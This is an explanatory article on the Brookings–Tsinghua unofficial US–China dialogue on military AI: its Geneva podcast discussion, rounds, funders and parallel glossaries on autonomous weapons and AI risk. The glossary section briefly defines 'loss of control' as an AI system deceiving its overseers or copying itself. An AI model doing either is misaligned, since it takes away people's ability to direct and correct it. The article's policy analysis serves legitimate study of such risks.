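# Unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security: the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the 2026 Geneva discussion of it

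## The Geneva conversation and what track II means

In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, a group of American and Chinese experts has met privately since October 2019 to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and how it could affect both countries' security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, brings the Americans, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing brings the Chinese. By August 2026, CISS had counted 14 rounds. Brookings describes the subject as AI and national security, while CISS describes it as AI and international security. The participants hold no government posts and cannot sign anything for Washington or Beijing, and either government can ignore whatever they propose. Diplomats call such talks track II to distinguish them from official talks, which are track I.

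Because the meetings are private, outsiders depend a good deal on what the participants choose to tell them. One such account is Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Beijing Brief released on 1 July 2026 and lasting about 15 minutes. In it, Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, interviews R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Brookings. They talked in Geneva, on the sidelines of a UN conference where Edelman had just shared a stage with Xiao Qian of CISS. A few weeks before the episode came out, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold their own AI talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

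### The conference

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics on 18 and 19 June 2026, online and at the Palais des Nations, the UN's main building in Geneva. It was the second such conference, after one in March 2025. On the podcast Edelman calls the host "the UN Disarmament Agency", which makes it sound more important than it is. UNIDIR is a research institute, and its conference hosts talks and demonstrations, not negotiations between states. UNIDIR draws most of the programme from proposals by outside researchers, companies and officials. It says the 2026 audience was more than 320,000 people worldwide.

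The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists speakers from governments, international agencies, the military and industry. The first day dealt with technology and the second with governance. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, gave an on-stage interview on Thursday, and the software company Palantir ran a demonstration that afternoon. Friday's sessions featured staff of Microsoft and the German defence firm Helsing, a Kenyan army major, and a panel on what investors can do. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, shared the last panel with the French and South Korean ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum where states negotiate arms treaties.

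Edelman and Xiao appeared on the Friday, from 14:33 to 15:03, in a session called "Agreement in the age of algorithms", about how the two countries might develop shared norms in this field. Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, joined them. CISS (2026) describes Xiao's part as a keynote presentation on the dialogue's research findings and practical experience. The two institutions had met privately two days earlier, on Wednesday 17 June, for what CISS calls an intersessional meeting, one held between full rounds.

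Neither Brookings nor the speakers give a recording date for the podcast. Hass tells Edelman that he was "just on the stage" and mentions two days of listening to speakers, so the most likely date is Friday 19 June, after the session. The date matters a little because both men were making predictions about official talks three months before the presidents' next meeting.

The UNIDIR conference was separate from two other meetings on AI in Geneva. The first, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place on 6 and 7 July at the Palexpo convention centre. The General Assembly created it by resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United Nations (2026) describes it as the platform where all governments discuss cooperation on AI. Its themes ranged from the benefits of AI to human rights, and none was military. Hass and Edelman's podcast appeared five days before the Dialogue opened,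 but they were not talking about that event. The second was a set of exchanges on military AI that UN member states held from 15 to 17 June, directly before the UNIDIR conference. The CISS delegation attended both the exchanges and the conference.

### Hass, Edelman and Xiao

All three worked for their governments before they joined the dialogue. Hass spent 15 years in the US Foreign Service, including a posting to the embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. According to Brookings' *Ryan Hass*, he advised President Barack Obama on China and travelled with him on the 2014 state visit to Beijing. He also took part in Xi's return visit to Washington in 2015, and Edelman says on the podcast that Hass "functionally" ran it. Alongside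 his Brookings post he advises two consultancies, McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group.

Edelman began his career as a civil servant at the State Department, helped found its office for cyber affairs, and became the lead US negotiator on cybersecurity at the United Nations. According to the Brookings page *R. David Edelman*, he then spent six years in the Obama White House, first as director for cybersecurity at the National Security Council and later as a special assistant to the president on economic and technology policy. Brookings now lists him as director of an MIT project on technology, the economy and national security, and as a nonresident senior fellow, meaning he is affiliated with the think tank but not on its full-time staff. He is also a partner in a venture capital firm.

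Xiao has had a similar career. She was a Chinese diplomat from 2003 to 2014, serving in Russia and Britain, and then worked for the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She moved to Tsinghua in January 2019, nine months before the dialogue began, and helped set up CISS. CISS's *XIAO Qian* lists her current posts as deputy director of the center, vice dean of the university's institute for AI governance, and head of its international office. She also belongs to UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, an expert group. Within two weeks of the conference, the institute had signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua to formalise its work with CISS, as UNIDIR (2026) reported from Beijing.

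Xiao does not speak on the podcast. The two speakers, Hass and Edelman, are Americans who have both taken part in the dialogue for seven years, and one of the two host institutions produces the programme. Hass puts the sceptics' question to Edelman, but he is asking a colleague about a project they share. Their account is good evidence of what the American participants think they are doing and much weaker evidence of whether the talks have changed anything. The Chinese participants might describe the same meetings differently.

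### Track I, track 1.5 and track II

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "track two diplomacy" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations that might help settle their conflict. Practitioners later added "track 1.5" for talks that include both officials and non-officials. These two tracks and track one, which is official diplomacy, differ in who takes part and whom they speak for.

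| | Who attends | Whom they speak for | What they can commit to | US–China example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track I | Serving officials, up to heads of state | Their governments | Whatever their governments authorise, including a treaty | The AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials and outside experts together | Themselves; the officials usually come in a private capacity | Nothing binding | The Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, 2004–2019 |
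| Track II | Experts and former officials only | Themselves | Nothing binding | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |

The nuclear example comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that runs several dialogues of its own. Two research organisations took turns running the series in that example, and active and retired government and military officials took part, along with academics.

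Governments have reasons to send officials to such talks even though the officials can't agree to anything there. In *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, practitioners point out that an official who attends privately can depart from the approved talking points and float an idea to see how the other side reacts. If formal talks collapse, the officials still have somewhere to meet. Track II excludes officials and so loses that direct connection to policymaking, but the conversation may be franker. Participants generally know their government's position but aren't expected to defend it, and the same people can keep coming for years while administrations change. Someone then has to carry the ideas to people in office, through briefings, memos or articles, and the practitioners think both kinds of dialogue work best when they have some such connection.

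Talks can also move from one track to another. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization started among unofficial participants and later became government negotiations.

The categories in the table are less distinct in practice. On the podcast, Edelman compares track II to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, in which he took part for years, and says the two work "in exactly the same way". Their output is similar, since in both cases experts draft common understandings that governments can accept or reject. But governments choose the UN group's members, and Edelman's own UN work on cybersecurity was as a negotiator for the United States, so by the definitions above the group is much closer to track I.

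The Chinese side's ties to its government raise a different difficulty. In the same week as the conference, Xiao gave a presentation to the UN exchanges on how China understands the basic terms of military AI, drawing on official documents and positions. Ambassador Shen met the CISS delegation, briefed it on China's positions and encouraged its academic work. These contacts don't make Xiao an official, but they show how close to a government a track II participant can be. The American participants, who have worked in the White House, also know their government well. Some scholars use "track 1.5" for meetings where non-officials arrive with something close to instructions from their governments, but outsiders have no good way to check whether they have.

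### What Hass and Edelman discussed

Roughly the first six minutes concern the dialogue itself. Hass asks what has held it back, and Edelman answers that it has always relied on "mutual interest" in the absence of trust. The two governments distrust each other on AI as on much else, and the state of the wider relationship weighs on any academic exchange. His aims for the talks are fairly modest: new ideas for officials, a better sense on each side of where the technology and the other country are heading, and policies that at least overlap when the two sides can't agree. As an example of a shared worry, he says that non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists, could use AI to hack computer systems or make biological weapons. He cites the Cold War as precedent, when Washington and Moscow still managed at times to discuss security. Hass then says that he has met scepticism about track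 II inside and outside government. Edelman replies that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials are too busy for what he calls "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". He concedes that track II can never claim more access than track I and can hope to contribute better ideas at most.

They then turn to the prospects for official talks, with Edelman asking the questions for a while. Hass reasons that Trump and Xi must have meant to show some progress by September, because when they announced the talks in Beijing they knew they would meet again in Washington that month. He calls the Biden administration's single attempt at an AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides had done too little groundwork and arrived with different ideas of the meeting's agenda and purpose. This time, he argues, diplomats should settle both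 beforehand. Hass thinks the liveliest topic is AI's power to strengthen cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman adds bioterrorism, which he says Chinese contacts have raised too, though he doubts that the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive. Neither man expects steady progress. Hass says that in his seven years of the dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing before the work jumped forward, and he allows for the same pattern in official talks. Edelman is struck that people in Beijing now admit that their government can't keep up with the technology, a complaint he has heard in Washington for 15 or 20 years. He also finds it remarkable that AI is among the top five issues for two presidents. He remembers Obama raising hacking with Xi at their summit at Sunnylands, in California, and sees continuity between American administrations of both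 parties in their willingness to discuss such issues.

The last part, from about the eleventh minute, covers the United Nations and global governance of AI. Edelman says the range of ideas at the conference surprised him. Many people want one institution to take charge of AI, and someone in the hallway told him that the world needs an IAEA for AI. He says the idea has "great clarity" and expects the pressure for it to grow, above all from poorer countries that feel they receive the rules on AI without helping to write them. But he has doubts, because if national governments cannot keep pace with the technology, international organisations may be slower still. "Intergovernmental" UN processes also generally exclude companies and civil society groups, which is awkward for a technology that private firms largely invented, with help from universities. He thinks it was vital that both groups took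 part in governing the internet. He would prefer several interlocking layers of governance, in which international organisations find the tasks that only they can do. He still expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the front of the global discussion, because those two countries have the most to gain and lose.

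## How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is run

### Where the idea came from

The talks that Hass and Edelman described in Geneva grew out of a worry about arms races. Chris Meserole, who directed Brookings' AI work and helped start the dialogue, explained that worry at a public webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). When one country invests heavily in a new technology with military uses, a rival notices and does the same, and each keeps responding to the other until they can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. By about 2018, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about AI in these terms. AlphaGo, a program that could beat the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many of them that AI was improving very fast. Yet the two governments barely discussed AI with each other, and Meserole feared that each would misread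 what the other was building.

He started with two countries instead of the whole world because, in his reading of the history of nuclear weapons, the useful norms took hold between two powers first and then spread. He hoped that norms for AI could spread the same way.

Xiao Qian traces the dialogue to July 2019, when CISS held a special session on AI and its governance at Tsinghua's eighth World Peace Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. Afterwards, she recalled at the webinar, people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and asked whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit the project to Fu and to John Allen, then president of Brookings, and add that CISS had been studying AI's effect on security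 since 2018.

At the webinar, Andrew Forrest, who founded the Minderoo Foundation, gave another account of the project's origin, tracing it to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader" about an AI arms race. The accounts are compatible, since a donor, a researcher and two heads of institutions could all have been thinking about the same danger, but only Xiao said who asked whom.

### Money, venues and rounds

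Two private organisations paid for the talks: Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a statement from spring 2024, names both as funders but gives no amounts. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, also listed them as organisers of the first three rounds, alongside Brookings and CISS. In January 2025 Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, thanked only Minderoo and said the dialogue would not be possible without it. Andrew Forrest of Minderoo has his own goal of making "no harm to citizens" a rule of warfare. Before Forrest spoke, Kahl reminded the audience that Brookings is independent and that speakers' views are their own.

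Kahl counted 11 rounds by that date, and three more had followed by June 2026. The table shows six of the 14.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | AI-enabled weapons |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | AI-enabled weapons |
| 3 | October 2020 | Online | AI-enabled weapons |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | The first six terms of the glossary |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Levels of AI risk, loss of control, non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
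| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, levels of AI risk, non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the two countries were at their lowest. There were 14 rounds between October 2019 and February 2026, which is consistent with that. The teams met online during the pandemic. Kahl and Brookings both say the in-person meetings take place in third or neutral countries, which is true of the later ones in the table, but the first was in Beijing. Munich is convenient in February because the Munich Security Conference brings defence and foreign policy people there. Kahl said the 12th round, planned for February 2025, would take place on the sidelines of that conference.

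The agenda has changed a good deal. Allen listed four questions that occupied the first three rounds:

- Should any targets or areas be off limits to AI-enabled weapons?
- How could human oversight, and the legal principle of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm out of scale with the military gain, prevent unintended escalation?
- Should some data be off limits for training these weapons, and should countries agree not to corrupt each other's training data?
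- What part should the two countries play in making international norms?

All four are about weapons. Five years later, according to CISS (2025), the Dubai round centred on a framework for ranking AI risks. CISS (2026) reports that the two teams then spent much of the Munich round on "loss of control" (AI systems escaping human direction) and on the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

By 2020 the Chinese side had proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu still listed this kind of classification as a topic that unofficial talks could explore.

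### The people in the room

Fu and Allen gave the dialogue its early standing. Fu had been ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and had chaired the parliamentary foreign affairs committee where Xiao once worked, according to the author's note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Allen, a retired four-star US Marine Corps general, had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan. Kahl, who later took over the American delegation, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and teaches at Stanford. Da Wei, director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai.

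Several participants below them do most of the explaining in public. Meserole left Brookings and by 2025 was running the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, but he continued to attend the dialogue. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, wrote many of the crisis exercises. The Chinese team includes Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined in September 2023 through the working group on terminology. Sun Chenghao and Qi Haotian also belong to CISS's AI project team, and both contributed essays to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

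Most of these people are former officials or security scholars, and none is known mainly for building AI systems. Engineers may well be among the other participants, since more than 30 people attended in Dubai and more than 40 in Munich three months later. Frank conversation is harder in a group that large, so the dialogue's working rules matter more as the group grows.

### The working rules

The organisers first agree on the venue, topics, format and participants. Before the early rounds, each side also sent the other memos on how it understood particular subjects. The first three rounds lasted one day each, and the two most recent lasted two days each. Since the early rounds, the teams have added a glossary of AI terms and exercises built around imaginary crises, which give participants more specific subjects to debate than the overall state of US–China relations.

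Meserole thinks privacy did much to make the conversation possible. The participants agreed at the outset not to publicise what they were doing, so nobody had to worry about how a remark would look in print. Brookings adds that the teams were discreet because they wanted to help the two governments gain enough confidence to discuss the subject directly. Fu and Allen published their essays in December 2020, about 14 months after the first round, although Meserole remembers "a few years" passing before the group published anything. Fu and Allen said then that they had kept the findings confidential "until now". The group has become steadily more open since, with the glossary in 2024, the webinar in 2025 and the appearance on a UN stage in 2026.

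Dinners and side conversations are also part of the method. Meserole admits this sounds very basic, but he calls such moments "incredibly powerful" for building trust between people whose governments have little of it. Luckily, the teams had met twice in person before the pandemic forced them online, so they already knew each other.

It also helps that the same people return, because newcomers need time to learn what the other side has already said and which arguments have made no progress. Kahl speaks of "consistent teams" across two American administrations. The teams do take new members, such as Dong, who arrived in 2023, first through a working group.

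The Chinese side has more experts than attend any one round. Xiao told the webinar that CISS draws on a pool of somewhere between 20 and 30 (the automated transcript garbles the exact figure), not all of whom can attend every time. They meet among themselves from time to time, discuss new developments in military technology and contribute to the project in other ways. A CISS forum in January 2026 gives some idea of the experts the center has contact with. According to CISS (2026), nearly 30 experts came to discuss AI and international security, from Peking, Fudan and other universities and from the National Defense University, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The forum was a separate event, so its guests did not necessarily contribute to the dialogue.

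Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutions also invited official observers to the talks and sent summary reports to government departments. By the definitions in the previous section, a meeting attended by serving officials is closer to track 1.5, even if the officials only listen. Xiao and Zhu still call the project track II, as does Brookings, and the label fits the participants who speak. But the governments seem to have known more about these meetings than the word "unofficial" suggests.

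### The memos on how AI fails

Meserole thinks the early memos with the most impact were those on failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. His reason concerns what each side believes about the other.

If American officers think the Chinese military does not understand how unreliable AI can be, they will expect it to put AI weapons into service quickly and with little testing. Every month they spend on their own tests then looks like a month's lead for China, so they are tempted to cut the tests short. Chinese officers who think the same about the Americans face the same temptation. Both countries could then field systems that neither trusts, based on beliefs about each other that may be false.

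After each team had read the other's memo on how AI systems work and fail, no participant could go home and say that the other country's experts were ignorant of the danger. Meserole says participants were able to use this to answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service before it was ready.

The memos are private, but the essays Fu and Allen published in 2020 probably cover some of the same ground. Fu worried about training data that is biased, or that another country has contaminated so that a system gives commanders false reconnaissance. She also worried that machines lack common sense and cannot explain themselves well, which makes them poor partners for people in a battle. Allen wrote that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected or poorly understood ways, act so fast that a conflict could escalate rapidly, and may hit civilians by mistake. The two lists have a lot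 in common, which is consistent with Meserole's claim that both sides understood the technology.

Meserole's argument addresses only one reason a military might cut corners. A military may know that its rival understands the risks and still expect it to take them, perhaps because the rival fears falling behind. Scholars and former officials wrote the memos, and they do not decide when a weapon enters service. Meserole gives no example of either country slowing a programme because of the memos.

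### What slowed the work

Xiao told the webinar that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". She said that dialogue became harder as new sanctions accumulated. She did not specify which sanctions, but in her 2026 essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues she complains about export controls and investment restrictions. She and Zhu described the academic discussions from 2019 to 2024 as moving "haltingly". The two teams had tried to work out confidence-building measures, but the experts acknowledged that falling trust, military confrontation and technological competition made these less certain.

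Dong recalls that when substantive talks between the two countries had become increasingly difficult, the experts could still meet to work on terminology. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI that the participants could discuss, but that they were still waiting for comparable public documents from China.

On the Brookings podcast, Hass calls the progress "very jagged". That description fits the record, but it would also fit almost any long series of meetings, including a failing one. Any meeting without results can be counted as a period of no progress, and nobody can tell in advance whether sudden progress will follow.

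The participants also give different accounts of trust. Meserole describes a "high trust environment", and Xiao believes that the experts have built mutual understanding and trust, whereas Edelman says that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because trust is missing. Meserole and Xiao are probably talking about trust among the experts, who have had dinner together over several years, and Edelman about trust between their governments.

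### What outsiders cannot check

The glossary, the essays, and the dates and places of many rounds are public. Outsiders must rely on the participants for almost everything else, including what the memos contained, who the official observers were and which meetings produced the jumps that Hass mentions. CISS's notice of the Dubai round names two of the more than 30 people who attended, and its notice of the 2026 Munich round names no one.

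Other organisers are more open. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund hold a track II dialogue on the digital economy, also off the record. But the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out what the two delegations agreed and lists their members, without attributing remarks to individuals.

The participants' memories are not perfect either, as the first round in Beijing and the essays of 2020 show. These slips are small and give no reason to doubt anyone's honesty. A bigger problem is that the people who now speak about the talks at webinars and on podcasts are those who found them worthwhile and kept coming. Someone who thought the talks a waste of time would probably have stopped attending, and the public would never hear from that person.

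### Other unofficial channels on AI

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is one of many US–China channels that discuss AI. Some of the others cover the whole relationship, with AI as one subject among many. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, runs an annual track II dialogue of this kind, and Thornton and Sparkman (2026) report that its participants in May 2026 saw stabilisation as the most realistic near-term aim. A track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 brought Chinese government agencies and think tanks together with American participants, including the Asia Society. Its agenda included political trust, trade and cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a commercial and technical dialogue that covers semiconductors and mobile networks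 as well as AI.

Other dialogues focus on AI but not on its military uses. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs runs a China–US AI track II whose American chairs are Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Its third meeting, in February 2025, covered the risks of AI and how to govern them, and the Chinese delegation included a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu (Tencent News, *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, 2025). Scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where experts mainly from China and Western countries issue joint statements about the dangers of AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, is closely involved (IAPS, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*).

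The Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, organise a dialogue that is mainly about nuclear weapons. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports the dialogue, lists the effect of AI on nuclear security among the topics.

The projects most similar to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are two on military AI that also include experts from other countries. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, convened Chinese, American and international experts for two years to draft a code of conduct for military systems that use AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises what American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed after almost two years of track II discussion. It contains 22 recommended practices for testing military systems that use AI, and the organisation INHR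 publishes the full text.

These projects help to identify a meeting that readers could easily mistake for a round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In May 2024, the same week that American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, a group of experts from the two countries met unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes an unnamed former official and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, but does not name the host.

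The Thailand meeting was almost certainly part of the work behind the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft code of conduct, rather than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The unnamed official dated the series' interest in AI to about 2018, before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. Its participants had worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which matches the Centre's draft, and then on testing standards, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand. They also wanted rules for investigating an accident with an AI weapon, so that the other country could believe the fault had been found and fixed. The testing standards match the document that appeared seven months later, which also recommends standards for investigating serious incidents. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were busy that spring with the glossary, which they published in August.

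## The glossary: comparing what each side means

The two teams agreed that someone had to manage the risks of military AI, but they didn't always mean the same risks. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Dong Ting said that by the time she joined in 2023, everyone in international security was talking about AI risk. But some of the risks people listed, she said, were existing cybersecurity concerns that AI made worse, and the experts repeatedly had to ask which risks were new. Kahl said the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the teams could understand each other.

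In American military usage, a "decision point" is a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent for the term. The closest idea they could offer was the process by which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, weighs the situation in the field and decides what the troops will do. An American who asks for the decision points in an AI-assisted attack, expecting a list of times and places, could therefore get a description of how commanders reach decisions.

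### Two glossaries side by side

The teams' answer was to write two glossaries instead of one. Each side sets out its own country's definitions, from government publications where it can, and the two teams then compare them. They began in Munich in February 2024 with six terms:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

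Brookings explained that spring that the teams did not want the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition. Descriptions of the glossary often miss this. Forrest told the webinar about a "common glossary", and the state newspaper China Daily wrote of a shared one, though it also quoted Dong, who better described the purpose as "understanding why we define things differently".

Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024. Its Chinese companion, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries and lists the 14 members of the working group that wrote it. Two of them work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and two more are retired senior colonels. Brookings credits its experts only as a group.

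Some terms had no official definition. The Chinese group drew on a 2011 dictionary of military terms and on national technical standards, but pieced together its entry on "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholarship. The American entry under the same heading borrows an old technical definition of intelligence in unmanned systems and does not define a weapon, although "intelligentization" is a central aim of China's military modernisation.

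The later instalments moved from weapons to risks. At the 12th round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, the teams put forward 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both sets of definitions appeared that March. The American nine include strategic stability, dual-use technology, and intentional and unintentional escalation. The American side also set numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which it defined as an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The footnote cites a book on Pentagon planning in the 1960s. "Existential risk" has the same thresholds for the whole world, so an event could qualify even if most people were unharmed, whereas many people who write about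 AI use the term for extinction or something close to it.

The most recent addition is "loss of control", which the two sides define differently. The Americans define it as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry, which appears in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI, so he proposed one that covers cases where either the system fails to pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. He also lists another kind of loss of control, taken from a Chinese safety framework, in which extremists or terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American would call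 that misuse, since the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants. Tsinghua CISS posted Li's text on 20 January 2026, the day Brookings added the American entry.

### Is this drone an autonomous weapon?

The entries on autonomous weapons bear most directly on arms control. The American entry comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system still qualifies if an operator is watching and could override it.

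The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

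China's position comes from its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, part of which the Chinese glossary reproduces. The paper divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. Unacceptable weapons have at least five characteristics: they are lethal, they work without human control for the whole mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of the target or circumstances, and they learn in ways people cannot predict. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

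Suppose a crew launches a drone with a small warhead to find and destroy armoured vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square within two hours. Software picks the targets, and nobody approves individual strikes. The drone does not learn during the flight. The crew can call back one version by radio but not the other, which is designed for places where the enemy jams radio signals.

| Test | Drone with a recall link | Drone without one |
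|---|---|---|
| US: selects and attacks targets without further operator input | Yes | Yes |
| China: lethal | Yes | Yes |
| China: no human control during the whole mission | No, if the crew supervises it | Yes, unless choosing the area counts as control |
| China: impossible to stop once started | No | Yes |
| China: kills regardless of target or circumstances | No | No |
| China: learns beyond human prediction | No | No |

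Under the American definition, both versions are autonomous weapons and need senior review. The version without a link would be harder to approve, because the Pentagon's principles call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Under the Chinese position, neither drone is unacceptable, because neither has all five characteristics. But the drone without a link isn't acceptable either, since nobody can intervene once it is flying. The paper leaves open what states should do about this drone, which fits neither class.

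Even the drone with a link is a difficult case, because "human control" can mean different things. The Chinese glossary's entry on controllability is about people being able to supervise and stop a system, which this crew can do. In the same glossary, the working group describes "meaningful human control" as a scholars' phrase, not an official military term, and takes it to mean that a person confirms critical steps such as the target and the strike, neither of which this crew confirms. The American glossary's explanation of the phrase comes from a 2015 think-tank paper and also covers testing the weapon and training its operators, which happen long before any attack.

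Suppose the two governments announced a ban on autonomous weapons. If it used the American definition, it would cover both drones, as well as the guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship, so Washington would be very unlikely to accept it. If it used the Chinese definition of unacceptable weapons, it would cover neither drone, and probably very little that any military wants to buy. Few commanders would ask for a weapon that they cannot stop, that attacks anything and that behaves unpredictably. China can therefore support a ban without restricting its own programmes much, while an American official thinking of the Pentagon's definition might believe Beijing was offering far more.

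The two documents also have different purposes. The directive is an internal rule that American officers must follow. The Chinese paper is a diplomatic position addressed to other governments, and it doesn't explain how the Chinese military reviews its own weapons. Comparing them is still useful, but it can't show whose practice is stricter. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

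### The nuclear glossary of 2022

Xiao told the webinar that the teams' glossary had a precedent. In 2022, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a joint glossary of key nuclear terms, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions. She reasoned that if five governments could agree on such sensitive language, experts from two countries could try to do the same for AI.

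The nuclear glossary shows that rivals can finish this kind of work, but it has some weaknesses as a model for AI. Governments produced it, so officials can treat its wording as accepted by their own states, which they can't do with the AI glossaries. The nuclear powers also produced a joint text, which is what Xiao hoped for, while the AI teams have so far published separate ones. And ten years is a very long time in AI. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams added to their glossaries twice within 17 months, and by the end they were defining dangers that had not been on the agenda when the dialogue began. Parallel glossaries suit a subject that changes this fast better, because each side can revise its own entries without reopening a negotiation.

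### The argument over general AI

One of the sharpest differences at the webinar was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the American glossary does not define. Schneider described AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, as opposed to AI built for one narrow task, such as guiding a missile. She fears that leaders might let AGI decide when to start or escalate a war. Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all.

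Lu Chuanying, speaking only for himself, agreed. The systems he had used were good at producing text and images, but he did not believe the same technical path would lead to AGI. Dong gave two reasons for the gap between the teams. In Chinese thought, she said, intelligence tends to be seen as something people build up endlessly through experience, so claims of a finished general intelligence sound doubtful. She also said that Chinese start-ups need to make money quickly, so they concentrate on practical products. The second reason is more convincing, because investors' demands affect what companies build more directly than philosophical traditions do. The divide was not purely national. Dong added that many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years, and Xiao described a fierce debate inside China.

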